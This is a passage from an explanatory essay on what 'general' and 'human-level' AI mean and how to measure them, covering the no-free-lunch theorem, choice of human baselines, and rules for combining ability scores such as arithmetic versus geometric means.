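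The learning version is easy to check by hand with three cases, each labeled 0 or 1, which gives eight possible rules. A learner sees the labels of the first two cases and predicts the third. One learner, Copy, always repeats the second label, and another, Switch, predicts its opposite.

| Labels of the three cases | Copy | Switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
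| 0, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 0, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | Right | Wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 0 | Wrong | Right |
| 1, 1, 1 | Right | Wrong |

Both learners are right four times out of eight. Any other learner would be too, because any two labels it sees leave two possible rules, which disagree about the third case.

Suppose that in the actual world labels change at most once along the row, as when day turns to night. This rules out the rows 0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1. Copy is right in four of the remaining six cases and Switch in only two, so Copy is now the better learner.

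Almost all the rules the theorem averages over are noise that nobody could learn or would want to learn. With 1,000 cases instead of three, there are 2^1000 possible rules. Fewer than 2^100 of them, or less than one in 2^900, can be described in under 100 bits.

Our problems are not a random sample from that collection. Chollet, quoted by Yampolskiy, describes the universe itself as a specialised environment because of its particular laws of physics. Yampolskiy also cites the physicist Max Tegmark and colleagues, who argued that neural networks succeed partly because natural data tend to have symmetry and locality. Locality means that things mostly interact with what is near them, a regularity that LeCun's shuffled nerve would hide. A learner that assumes such regularities can do well on a very wide range of real problems.

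### Whether AI should therefore specialise

Goldfeder and colleagues are right that a learning method succeeds by fitting its problems. They also argue that a system that concentrates on a narrow task will usually beat one that uses some of its capacity on unrelated tasks. The theorem does not support this, because it implies that a learner has to assume something, but not that the assumption has to be narrow. The assumption that nearby things are related, for example, helps with photographs, weather and proteins. If all possible problems did count equally, specialists would do no better than other systems.

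Yampolskiy makes the opposite mistake when he writes that the theorem does not apply to an AI that can choose among many algorithms. A program that chooses among algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

The better argument for specialising is that resources are limited. Tasks can compete for a model's capacity, so that training on one makes it worse at another, a problem called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues make this point, and their main example of successful specialisation is AlphaFold, whose designers tailored its architecture and training to predicting the shapes of proteins. Goldfeder and colleagues doubt that a system that also folded laundry would predict those shapes as well. But they concede that training on several tasks can help if the tasks have a common structure, so one has to find out which effect is larger in each case.

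The amount of data matters too. Suppose a developer has 100 hours of training to spend, and an hour on task B teaches a system as much about task A as 0.6 hours on A itself. If there is plenty of data on A, a specialist gets 100 hours' worth of training on A, while a system that divides its time equally between the two tasks gets 50 + 30 = 80. But if the data on A run out after 50 hours, the specialist gets only 50 and the other system still gets 80. Specialising is therefore likely to be worthwhile for an important task with plenty of data, but not for one with little data and many related tasks.

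Goldfeder and colleagues also argue that some planning problems become unmanageable in the worst case, so a planner that had to cope with every environment would be hopelessly slow. This is true, but most journeys and projects are not the worst case. They further argue that some apparently general models send each input to specialised parts of the network, and so succeed by specialising internally. But "general" describes the range of things a system can do, and one system can do many things by using different mechanisms.

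### What the g factor measures

Psychologists talk about general intelligence for a different reason. People's scores on different mental tests are correlated, and psychologists use factor analysis to model these correlations by assuming that all the scores partly depend on a hidden quantity, called the g factor.

Suppose a vocabulary test, a number puzzle and a shape puzzle correlate with the hidden factor at 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. If the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between any two of them is the product of their correlations with the factor, which is 0.56 for vocabulary and numbers, 0.48 for vocabulary and shapes, and 0.42 for numbers and shapes. Psychologists infer the factor from correlations like these. Squaring a test's correlation with the factor gives the share of the variance, or differences between people's scores, that the factor explains. Here it explains 64%,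 49% and 36%, or about half on average.

None of this measures how broad human ability is. Correlations describe differences between people, so an ability that everybody lacks, such as flying, has no effect on the correlation between running fast and jumping well. Chollet, whom Yampolskiy also quotes here, adds that test designers only include tasks that humans can do, and check their tests against things that humans value, such as success at school.

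Applying these tests to machines is also risky. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, note that language models can score above the human average on IQ tests. They argue that IQ scores correlate, at best, with some wider abilities in one species, humans. A language model with a high score may lack those abilities.

Researchers can instead look for a common factor among AI models, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. David Ilić did this in *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (2023), with 1,232 models from one public leaderboard and 88 from another, and found that a single factor explained 85% of the variance in their scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor across 591 models and 12 tests, along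 with a narrower one that combined knowledge with reading and writing. But in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) needed three factors to explain how 29 models did on 27 tasks, which they identified as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling.

A common factor could have more mundane explanations than general ability. Larger models usually get more data and computing power and do better at nearly everything, much as older children beat younger ones at both spelling and the high jump. In Ilić's data, model size correlated with the factor at 0.49. Many models on public leaderboards are modified copies of a few originals, so 1,232 entries represent far fewer independent models. Benchmarks often use the same format, such as multiple choice, and a model trained on one benchmark's questions may also have been trained on another's.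 Ilić and Gignac left open whether their factor reflected intelligence or achievement, meaning acquired knowledge and expertise.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may differ for current ones. Even a factor that explained 100% of the variance would not show how a model would do on a task unlike any of those tested.

### Generality relative to a set of tasks

If no system is good at everything, anyone who calls a system general needs to say over what range. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines AGI mathematically as a relation between a system and four other things: a family of tasks, a distribution that gives the probability of each task, a measure of performance, and a budget of resources such as time and memory. The system has to meet nine requirements, including adapting to new tasks, combining skills and judging how likely it is to succeed.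 To meet the breadth requirement, it must reach a certain score on all but a small, stated share of the tasks drawn from the distribution.

Majumdar then proves that the same system can be an AGI under one distribution and not under another. The proof takes a task the system does well and a task it does badly, and compares a distribution containing only the first with one containing only the second. This result is close to a truism, but it implies that Deep Blue can meet the formal requirement of breadth if chess is the only task. Somebody therefore still has to judge whether a stated distribution is varied enough to justify the word "general".

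Another theorem is about fragility. Majumdar writes that "arbitrarily small" changes in the distribution can make a system stop being an AGI, but the proof only covers changes larger than the share of failures that the definition allows. Suppose the definition allows a system to fail 5% of tasks, and it currently fails 1%. If 2% of its work is replaced by tasks that it always fails, its failure rate rises to just under 3%, and it still qualifies. It stops qualifying only when the replaced share passes about 4%. That is a small change for most workplaces, so the practical warning is sound, although "arbitrarily small" is too strong.

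Majumdar also concludes that a claim of AGI is undefined unless it specifies a distribution or a restricted set of distributions. A claim about a finite list of tasks is an exception. Another of the theorems shows that a system's lowest possible average score on such a list, over all distributions, equals its score on its worst task. A system that passes every task on the list therefore passes under every distribution, so nobody has to choose one. The claim still depends on the list, and adding a single hard task can overturn it.

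### Strange intelligence

Chilson and Schwitzgebel reach a similar view without theorems. They object to the idea that AI advances along a single scale from narrow to human-level to superintelligent, and they deny that intelligence has a highest point. Like Legg and Hutter, they think of intelligence as the capacity to achieve goals in environments, but they see no neutral way to weigh all the possible goals and environments. They write that one formula might put a system's intelligence at 3.56, while an equally plausible formula would give a very different result.

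Chilson and Schwitzgebel call typical human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange", because AI combines superhuman abilities with mistakes that few people would make, sometimes within the same field. For example, an image classifier may confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. This mistake would show that the system was far below us if intelligence were a single quantity, but they argue that a bizarre failure does not disprove general intelligence on its own, just as a high IQ score does not prove it. People fall for optical illusions, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. We also fail almost completely in the deep sea or in interstellar space.

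This seems to contradict Morris and colleagues, who let failures at ordinary human tasks count against a claim of AGI. The two views are compatible if they address different questions. Such a failure is good evidence that a system does not match people across ordinary human tasks, but poor evidence of how broad its abilities are overall. The failure may also matter for practical reasons, as the strawberry mistake would in a system that sorts food.

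Some comparisons are still safe without a neutral scale. Suppose a person scores 50 on each of 100 tasks, while Deep Blue scores 100 at chess and 0 on the other 99. The person has the higher weighted average unless chess gets more than half of the weight. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept this when they call chess machines narrower than humans "by almost any plausible metric". The office system that Ana and Bruno argued about is a closer case, but a comparison is still possible. It beats 90% of the workers on eight tasks and an average of 20% on the other two, so its weighted average falls below the middle of the group only if those two tasks carry more than 57% of the weight. Bruno could defend that weighting for a job that consists mostly of keeping promises to clients, but not easily for office work in general.

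## Choosing which humans to compare a system with

Ana and Bruno could compare their system with general office staff or with specialists. For claims about "human-level" AI, the usual comparisons are with the average adult, the educated adult, the working expert, the best individual and humanity as a whole.

### What speaks for each group

The average adult is the natural comparison for abilities that nearly everybody has, such as following a conversation or finding a cup in a cluttered kitchen, but is a very low standard for abilities that few people have learned. The median adult speaks no Finnish, so a system that knows ten words of it does better than the median adult. Educated adults are a better comparison for skills people learn at school, such as working out percentages, although this group leaves out many people who are plainly intelligent.

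Experts are the right comparison for anyone who wants to rely on a system instead of a professional. A patient gains little from hearing that an AI knows more medicine than most people. Levels of AGI compares systems with skilled adults from level 2 up for similar reasons, and Richard Ngo's t-AGI compares a system with experts who have a fixed amount of time. But experts are scarce and expensive, so studies often include only a few.

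A claim that a system is superhuman needs a comparison with the best individual, who shows what a human can do. However, the top score in a study depends on luck and on how many people took part. ARC Prize first used the second-best human as its baseline for ARC-AGI-3, then changed this because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score, as its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains.

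Comparing a system with humanity as a whole can mean comparing it with the best person in every field, or with people working together. Hassabis's example, the Boeing 747, was built by people working together. Humanity as a whole is the right standard for a claim that AI could replace a whole research community, but no individual could meet it.

A small group can do much better than its members. If three people are each right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026) tested whether people and language models could tell if "they" referred to one person or several. Twenty participants, picked for their accuracy on part of the test, averaged 78.5%, while a majority vote of 48 participants scored 86.2%. The best model scored 94.5%. A model that scored 82% would have beaten the twenty participants' average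 but not the majority vote, and its developers could have reported either as the comparison with humans.

### Google DeepMind's protocol

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, proposes a procedure for comparing an AI system with people. Researchers first test the system on a wide range of tasks covering ten mental faculties. Ideally, the tasks have never been public and an independent party has checked them. Researchers then give the same tasks to a large sample of people, with the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools.

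DeepMind's researchers propose comparing a system with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States. They want to sample widely to capture the range of human ability, but they also want to know how systems will do in real situations, which often require knowledge that people develop fully only as adults and with formal schooling. Anyone using the protocol still has to name the population, since a representative sample of Japan would differ from one of Nigeria.

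Finally, the researchers calculate the percentage of the sample that the system outperforms on each faculty. A system below the median on any faculty has a significant weakness and will probably struggle in some real settings. A system above the median on all ten is likely to do well in many settings. One at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. Even then, the paper calls for further scrutiny before drawing conclusions, because no practical sample includes the full range of human ability. Requiring the system to beat the top scorer would be a stronger test, but the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate.

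Far fewer than half of people would score above the median on all ten faculties. If the scores were independent, only one person in 1,024 would do so. The scores are correlated, so the true share is higher than that. A system that passes this test therefore has more even abilities than a typical person.

For skills that depend on special training, however, a high percentile can be easier to reach than it sounds. Suppose a sample of 1,000 adults includes five lawyers. A system that knows more law than the 995 non-lawyers and two of the lawyers outperforms 99.7% of the sample but still knows less than the median lawyer. Levels of AGI avoids this problem by comparing systems with skilled adults. DeepMind's newer protocol is better suited to broad faculties like attention and memory than to professional knowledge.

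The rule about tools matters because the protocol tests whole systems, including any tools built into them. If a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test no longer measures its memory. Giving people the same search engine makes the comparison fairer, but the test then compares how well the people and the system search.

### Giving people a fair test

Testing people and programs under identical conditions can still favour one side. A program can answer 10,000 questions in a row without getting tired. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, warn that fatigue, poor memory for instructions and even a small screen can lower people's scores for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. People can also have an unfair advantage if they bring experience that the program never had.

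Cowley and colleagues advise researchers to match the test items for people and programs, choose deliberately between novices and experts, and run a small pilot to check that participants understand the task and that the pay is fair. Online studies should include easy questions that reveal who isn't paying attention. Members of the research team should not serve as the human participants. Researchers should report how much people's scores varied as well as the average. These precautions are ordinary in psychology, but Cowley and colleagues found prominent comparisons that lacked them. One claim that a program had surpassed humans at classifying images relied on one person's results.

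Practice and pay can make a baseline much stronger. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems choose research experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience. It paid each of them to read up on the field for 4 to 16 hours and write a short review before seeing the full task. They then had the same time, computing budget and AI coding assistant as the systems. At least two experts tried each task, and the best attempt became the baseline, which makes it higher than a typical expert's result. If a system and two experts were equally able and each made one attempt, the system would come first only a third of the time.

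Readers can judge such choices only if they know about them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) sets out what AI developers should report when they test for dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Developers who used a human baseline should report who the participants were, how they recruited them and got them to perform, how well the participants did, and how their test differed from the AI's. Developers who did not use one should explain why and offer another comparison. The paper notes that some developers have claimed scores "above human average" without making clear how expert the humans were.

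The answer key needs checking too, because people can disagree with it. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks about matters like irony, moral judgment and social situations. On average, people's answers agreed with the official ones 69.7% of the time. On a benchmark about whether a remark is supportive, agreement was 45%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A system that scored 90% on that benchmark would be far above "human level", but mainly because it agreed with whoever wrote the key. Ying and colleagues chose subjective topics on purpose, so the problem is probably smaller in mathematics. They also distinguish human-level from human-like, because a system can match people's accuracy while making quite different mistakes.

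Speakers should also say whether cost counts. AI Impacts' *Human-Level AI* (2014) asks whether a system that reproduces a person's work for ten billion dollars a year is human-level. Such a system is human-level if the claim is about what machines can do, but no employer would replace a worker with it at that price. Surveys of AI experts in 2016 and 2022 included cost in the definition by asking about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

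### Cases in which the choice changed the verdict

In the Divergent Association Task, a short creativity test, people list ten words that are as different in meaning as possible, and a computer measures how far apart the meanings are. *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared language models released between January 2023 and June 2025 with 100,000 people. Several leading models beat the average person, but none of them beat the average of the top half of people. Both comparisons used the same test and scoring, so the results differed only because of the choice of people.

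"Below the top half" here means below that group's average. With its randomness turned up, GPT-4 had an average score higher than 72% of the human scores, so it still beat many people in the top half. The groups also had an advantage, because Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues picked them by their scores on this same test. Some of those people were lucky the first time and would probably score lower if they took it again.

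GPT-4's lists were also more alike than people's, which the averages don't show. In the main comparison, 70% of GPT-4's lists contained the word "microscope" and 60% contained "elephant", while the most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of lists. Someone who needs one unusual list might prefer the model to an average person, but a thousand people would produce a more varied set of lists than a thousand runs of the model.

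Whether a language model forecasts better than humans can depend on which humans it is compared with. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the probability a forecaster gave and what happened, counted as 1 or 0, so lower is better. GPT-4.5, then the best model in the study's sample, scored 0.101. That was better than the median member of the public but worse than superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records, who scored 0.081. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) found a similar split on 464 other questions.

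A human baseline can go out of date. By July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute judged that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters. But its report *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the institute had last collected superforecasters' forecasts in 2024 and was relying on a statistical extrapolation.

Two forecasting contests that summer gave different impressions of how AI compares with people. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with hundreds of entrants, and that other AIs came second and fifth. Metaculus also set ten professional forecasters against AI systems. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals as a team finished ahead of the ten best systems, but not by a statistically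 significant margin, and that four of the professionals individually beat every AI. The two contests may have differed in their questions and AI entrants as well as their human participants. But the results of the second contest alone support describing AI as either level with a team of professionals or behind the best individual professionals.

### A system between the amateurs and the experts

Suppose a system takes exams in four fields, each marked out of 100. All the scores are invented.

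| Field | Median adult | System | Median expert in the field | Best person in the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 20 | 60 | 75 | 95 |
| Medicine | 15 | 65 | 80 | 97 |
| Statistics | 10 | 55 | 70 | 98 |
| Translation | 5 | 70 | 85 | 99 |
| Average | 12.5 | 62.5 | 77.5 | 97.25 |

In every field, the system is above the median adult but below the median expert and the best person. It is human-level by only the first of these three standards.

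But the expert column combines scores from four different people. If experts are no better than the median adult outside their own fields, the median lawyer scores 75, 15, 10 and 5, an average of about 26. Even the best translator averages only 36. The system averages 62.5, higher than any of these people, although every expert beats it in their own field. Four median experts, each working in their own field, would beat it with an average of 77.5.

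A hospital that needs a doctor should therefore choose the doctor over the system, but a shopkeeper in a remote town who can consult only one adviser about contracts, illnesses, accounts and foreign letters would do better with the system.

### The argument that AI has already reached human level

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks use this difference between one person and many in a February 2026 Nature article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. They start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. People are the clearest example of general intelligence, so it can't require knowing everything, never making mistakes or mastering every field, because no individual does any of these. They argue that a system also doesn't have to work like a brain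 or surpass humans.

We are left to judge AI by its behaviour, as we judge other people. Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California describes the article's three tiers of evidence. The lowest is ordinary conversation and literacy. The next includes gold medals at academic olympiads and PhD-level problem-solving in several fields, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery. According to the article, leading language models had already reached the first two tiers, and few people ever reach the third. Chen concluded that if individual humans have general intelligence, current models do too.

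The argument refutes the demand that a "human-level" system be the best at everything. That standard compares the system with humanity as a whole, and no individual human would meet it. At least two other standards remain. A system could be required to beat typical people at most tasks, or to match some person at everything that person can do. Ana and Bruno's system meets the first of these, but it is better than only ten of the workers at keeping track of promises, so it could match at most ten of them at everything they can do.

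*Turing cycles* (2026), a philosopher's reply to Chen and his colleagues, calls human-level intelligence a "grab bag" of abilities and answers the question in their title with yes in one sense and no in another. Daniel Story, a reader of Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, made the more specific objection that Chen and his colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then accuse others of being biased towards humans for wanting AI to have a body. They could avoid this by explicitly leaving physical tasks out of their definition, as Morris and colleagues do.

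Tim Maudlin objected to judging people and machines by the same behaviour. We know that other people have brains like ours, which helps justify inferring their intelligence from their behaviour. Requiring more evidence of a machine's intelligence is therefore not necessarily prejudice. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus add in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that developers can train systems on material resembling the tests, so that performance drops when the situation changes slightly. This is a reason to test systems on new tasks, but it doesn't prove that they lack the abilities.

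Another commenter, Will Conner, thought the article dismissed agency too quickly. On one plausible view, a generally intelligent system must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and pursue them adaptively. Quattrociocchi and colleagues also hold that the original idea of AGI included pursuing goals autonomously, and that language models have no lasting goals. The history is mixed, since Gubrud's definition doesn't mention autonomy but the 2007 book that made the term known listed "autonomous self-control" as a requirement.

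Chen and his colleagues accept that current models do not start things unprompted, but reply that "intelligence does not require autonomy". They compare the models to an Oracle of Delphi that answers accurately but only when asked. They think autonomy matters for moral responsibility, and that people confuse it with intelligence because humans have both. Conner finds this reply inadequate. The oracle may show that something can be intelligent without autonomy, but his objection was about *general* intelligence, which might require more.

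The oracle example is stronger than Conner allows, because a simple program could query the oracle every morning about what needs doing and then carry out the answer. This harness could supply much of the missing initiative, but it can't guarantee that the system will notice when a plan has gone wrong or stick to a sensible goal for six weeks. People can test for these abilities. If a job needs them, they belong in the task set, whether or not they are part of intelligence.

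### Why human level is a poor threshold

AI Impacts explains why AI is unlikely to reach human level first and exceed it only later, although people often speak as if it will. If a human-level system has to be at least as good as a person at every relevant skill, it will be much better at many of them by the time it qualifies.

Suppose a job needs three skills, and a competent worker scores 100 on each. A system starts at 90, 60 and 20, and gains 20 points a year on all three. It matches the worker on the first skill after six months, the second after two years and the third after four years, when its scores are 170, 140 and 100. The weakest skill determines when the system matches the worker on all three, and by then it is ahead on the other two. It would have no lead only if all three skills reached 100 at the same time, or if the stronger ones stopped improving at 100. Some skills, such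 as spelling, have a ceiling, but a system can still perform them faster or more cheaply.

A system may not need all three skills. Chess programs beat the world champion by searching through far more positions than a person could, without a grandmaster's intuition. A system could likewise do a whole job while remaining worse than people at a skill they rely on to do it.

Many effects of AI also depend on thresholds other than human skill, such as price. AI Impacts imagines machines that replace every hairdresser by giving slightly worse haircuts very cheaply. Conversely, a system could equal the best hairdresser and have no effect if each haircut cost a million dollars.

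The best case for keeping human level as a threshold is that a single remaining human step can limit the speed of a whole process. If AI instantly does nine hours of a ten-hour job and a person still has to do the tenth, the work goes at most ten times faster. Once AI can do the last hour too, human working speed no longer sets a limit. Someone who wants to know when a job will need no people can therefore reasonably ask when AI will be good enough at every part the job really requires. That date would be too late for someone worried about fraud, because a system that writes convincing fake bank letters can do harm even if it can't do anything else a bank clerk does.

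## Combining many abilities into one score

The ten results Ana and Bruno argued about averaged 76, but the lowest was 10, and the verdict depended on which number they used. The best-known attempt to measure AGI as a percentage has the same problem.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It uses Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory (CHC), the leading psychological account of how human mental abilities fit together, to work out what such an adult can do. CHC has three layers, with the g factor at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Psychologists built it from studies of how people's test scores correlate, and nearly all major IQ tests now follow it.

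Hendrycks and colleagues derived ten broad abilities from CHC and made each worth 10% of a system's AGI score. They divided each ability's ten points among narrower skills. Reasoning, for example, has four points for working out a rule from examples, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know and believe, one for planning, and one for adapting when the rules change without notice. The AGI score is the sum of the points a system earns.

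| Ability | Example of what it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding a warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Algebra, geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Planning a trip around fixed flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Putting nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
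| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address the user gave earlier that day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not making up facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Counting the people in a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing a talk | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copying out text against the clock | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on long-term memory storage. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) explain that models like these stop learning when their training ends, so they start each session with no memory of the last. Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thinks ordinary engineering can probably close the other gaps, but the memory gap needs a breakthrough.

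A score of 57% means that GPT-5 earned 57% of the points, not that it outperformed 57% of people. A score of 100% represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so a graduate who has forgotten calculus would score lower.

These results are also old. GPT-4 came out in 2023 and GPT-5 in August 2025. The project's website still listed only these two models in August 2026, and no scores for later ones seem to have appeared elsewhere. At least one part of the profile is probably out of date. GPT-5 scored zero out of four points for avoiding made-up facts, but One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (November 2026) reports that the weaknesses of Anthropic's newest model are no longer mainly simple errors or hallucinations. That report is based on a user's impression rather than a new run of the tests.

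In 2025 Khoja estimated a 50% chance that a company would publicly release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on his article with Hiscott, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast. But a system with full marks on nine abilities and half marks on memory storage would score 95%. Whether such a system is nearly an AGI depends on how far strength in one ability can make up for weakness in another.

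### How far strengths make up for weaknesses

Adding up points treats all of them as interchangeable. A system that loses ten points for memory can win them back by improving at mathematics and hearing. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could then appear general while completely lacking an essential ability. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of averages called generalized means:

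M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) ÷ n]^(1/p)

Here the s's are the scores, n is the number of scores, and p is an exponent that controls how much weight low scores get. The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and then raises that average to the power 1/p.

Suppose a system scores 90% on one ability and 10% on another. With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, of 50%. With p = ½, it averages the square roots of the scores and squares the result, giving 40%. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product, or 30%. With p = −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, 18%. As p falls further, the result approaches the lower score, 10%.

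Fourati calculates the mean for every exponent p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, calling this a measure of coherence. A system with equal scores on everything gets the same mean at every p, so its coherence score equals its arithmetic mean. Using the first version of the scores, Fourati calculated a coherence score of 24% for GPT-5, whose arithmetic mean was 58%, and 7% for GPT-4, whose arithmetic mean was 27%.

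The next table applies these rules to the later scores, in which GPT-5 has 57%, and then to a hypothetical case in which GPT-5 improves only at memory storage.

| Rule | GPT-5 as scored | Memory storage at 1 out of 10 | Memory storage at 5 out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 57% | 58% | 62% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 49% | 57% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 37% | 53% |
| Lowest score | 0% | 10% | 30% |
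| Fourati's average of means | 23% | 48% | 57% |

The geometric mean in the last column is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores. The product is 9 × 10 × 10 × 7 × 4 × 5 × 4 × 4 × 6 × 3 = 36,288,000, and its tenth root is 5.7 out of 10. If any score is zero, the product and the mean are also zero.

Each rule goes with a different view of how abilities combine:

- Under the arithmetic mean, a point gained anywhere makes up for a point lost anywhere else.
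- Under the geometric mean, doubling one score makes up for halving another, but nothing makes up for a zero.
- Under the harmonic mean, strengths make up for even less, so the result stays close to the weakest scores.
- Under the lowest-score rule, strengths make up for nothing, and no improvement counts unless it is in the weakest ability.
- Fourati's average is a compromise between the first three.

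The right way to combine scores depends on the work. If every task needs only one ability, and all ten abilities come up equally often, the arithmetic mean fairly summarizes how well a system will do. But if every task needs all ten, a system that is perfect at nine and incapable of the tenth will finish none of them. Hendrycks and colleagues lean towards the second view, writing that complex tasks seldom use one ability alone and comparing a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts. Their arithmetic mean fits badly with this view, and they admit that the total can mislead. They give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but 0% on memory storage, and so would suffer from a kind of amnesia. If it had full marks on everything else, it would score about 38% on Fourati's measure.

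Fourati's number has its own weaknesses. The geometric mean of GPT-5's scores is exactly 0, but he reports 16% because he replaces every zero with a floor of one in a million to keep the formula working. A floor a thousand times lower would give 8%, and a floor of 1% would give 39%. The coherence score also depends on the range of exponents. GPT-5's single zero brings nearly all the results for negative exponents close to 0, so averaging from 0 to 1 instead would raise its coherence score from 23% to about 45%. Most of the gain in the table comes from the first point for memory storage, so for GPT-5 the measure mainly reflects whether any score is zero.

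Fourati supports the 24% figure by noting that it is much closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles on which versions of the model scored between 10% and 18%. But a benchmark score depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles. By July 2026, AI had saturated the benchmarks that came before ARC-AGI-3, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. If the agreement were more than a coincidence, the newer models' coherence should also have risen to nearly 100%, and nobody has shown that it did.

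Fourati also applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, on which Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first with 67%. One benchmark consists of very hard competition mathematics, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 1% on it. Most people would score about 0%, so the measure would make them look incoherent too. Penalising low scores makes sense only if a low score means falling short of an ordinary human standard.

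Under all these rules, a system scores 100% only if it has full marks on every ability. The choice of rule therefore affects claims about how close a system is to AGI, but not whether it fully meets the definition. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) accordingly finds that the systems Hendrycks and colleagues tested do not qualify as AGI, because they would have to match a well-educated adult on every ability.

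### Whether equal weights are arbitrary

Nothing in CHC implies that hearing and reasoning should count equally. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, saying they chose equal weights to prioritize breadth and that other weightings could be reasonable. The weights within each ability are just as debatable. For example, knowledge of culture is worth two points and planning only one.

Equal weights do not give the abilities equal influence either. Reynolds (2026) points out in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that the parts of a total can contribute unequally if some vary more than others. The total rose by 30 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5, with seven points coming from reasoning and only one from general knowledge, although both are worth 10%. Reynolds also questions whether points in different fields are comparable, since putting law and mathematics on the same scale doesn't make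 a five-point gain in one equal to a five-point gain in the other.

The way we divide up abilities implicitly weights them. Knowledge, literacy and mathematics supplied 29 of GPT-5's 57 points. If we merged these three into one ability called "school learning" and gave the resulting eight abilities equal weight, GPT-5's score would fall to 47%. If we instead merged memory storage with memory retrieval, the score would rise to 61%. The geometric mean would rise from 0% to 54%, because a single memory score of 2 would replace the separate scores of 0 and 4.

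Splitting an ability into parts can sharply lower its score when a strict rule combines them. Fourati recalculated GPT-5's hearing score as a geometric mean of its five parts, and it fell from 60% to nearly 0% because the model scored zero on rhythm, musical judgment and telling similar speech sounds apart. He concludes that the published scores are inflated. But a person with no ear for music would also lose nearly all credit for hearing under this rule, however well they followed a conversation. Strict rules therefore need an especially careful list of essential abilities.

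GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so its combined score is at least as high under any choice of weights. The claim that GPT-5 was "halfway to AGI", however, depends on the weights. Its score would be 100% if all the weight were on mathematics and 0% if it were all on memory storage.

### DeepMind's profile without a total

Reporting a separate score for each ability, without adding them up, avoids the argument about weights. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend reporting a system's cognitive profile alongside its total score. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* reports only the profile.

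DeepMind's taxonomy has eight basic faculties:

- perception
- generation, which covers producing speech, text and actions
- attention
- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition, or monitoring and controlling one's own thinking
- executive functions, such as planning and resisting an impulse

Two other faculties, problem solving and social cognition, use several of the basic ones together. A system's result on each faculty is the percentage of a sample of educated adults that it outperforms.

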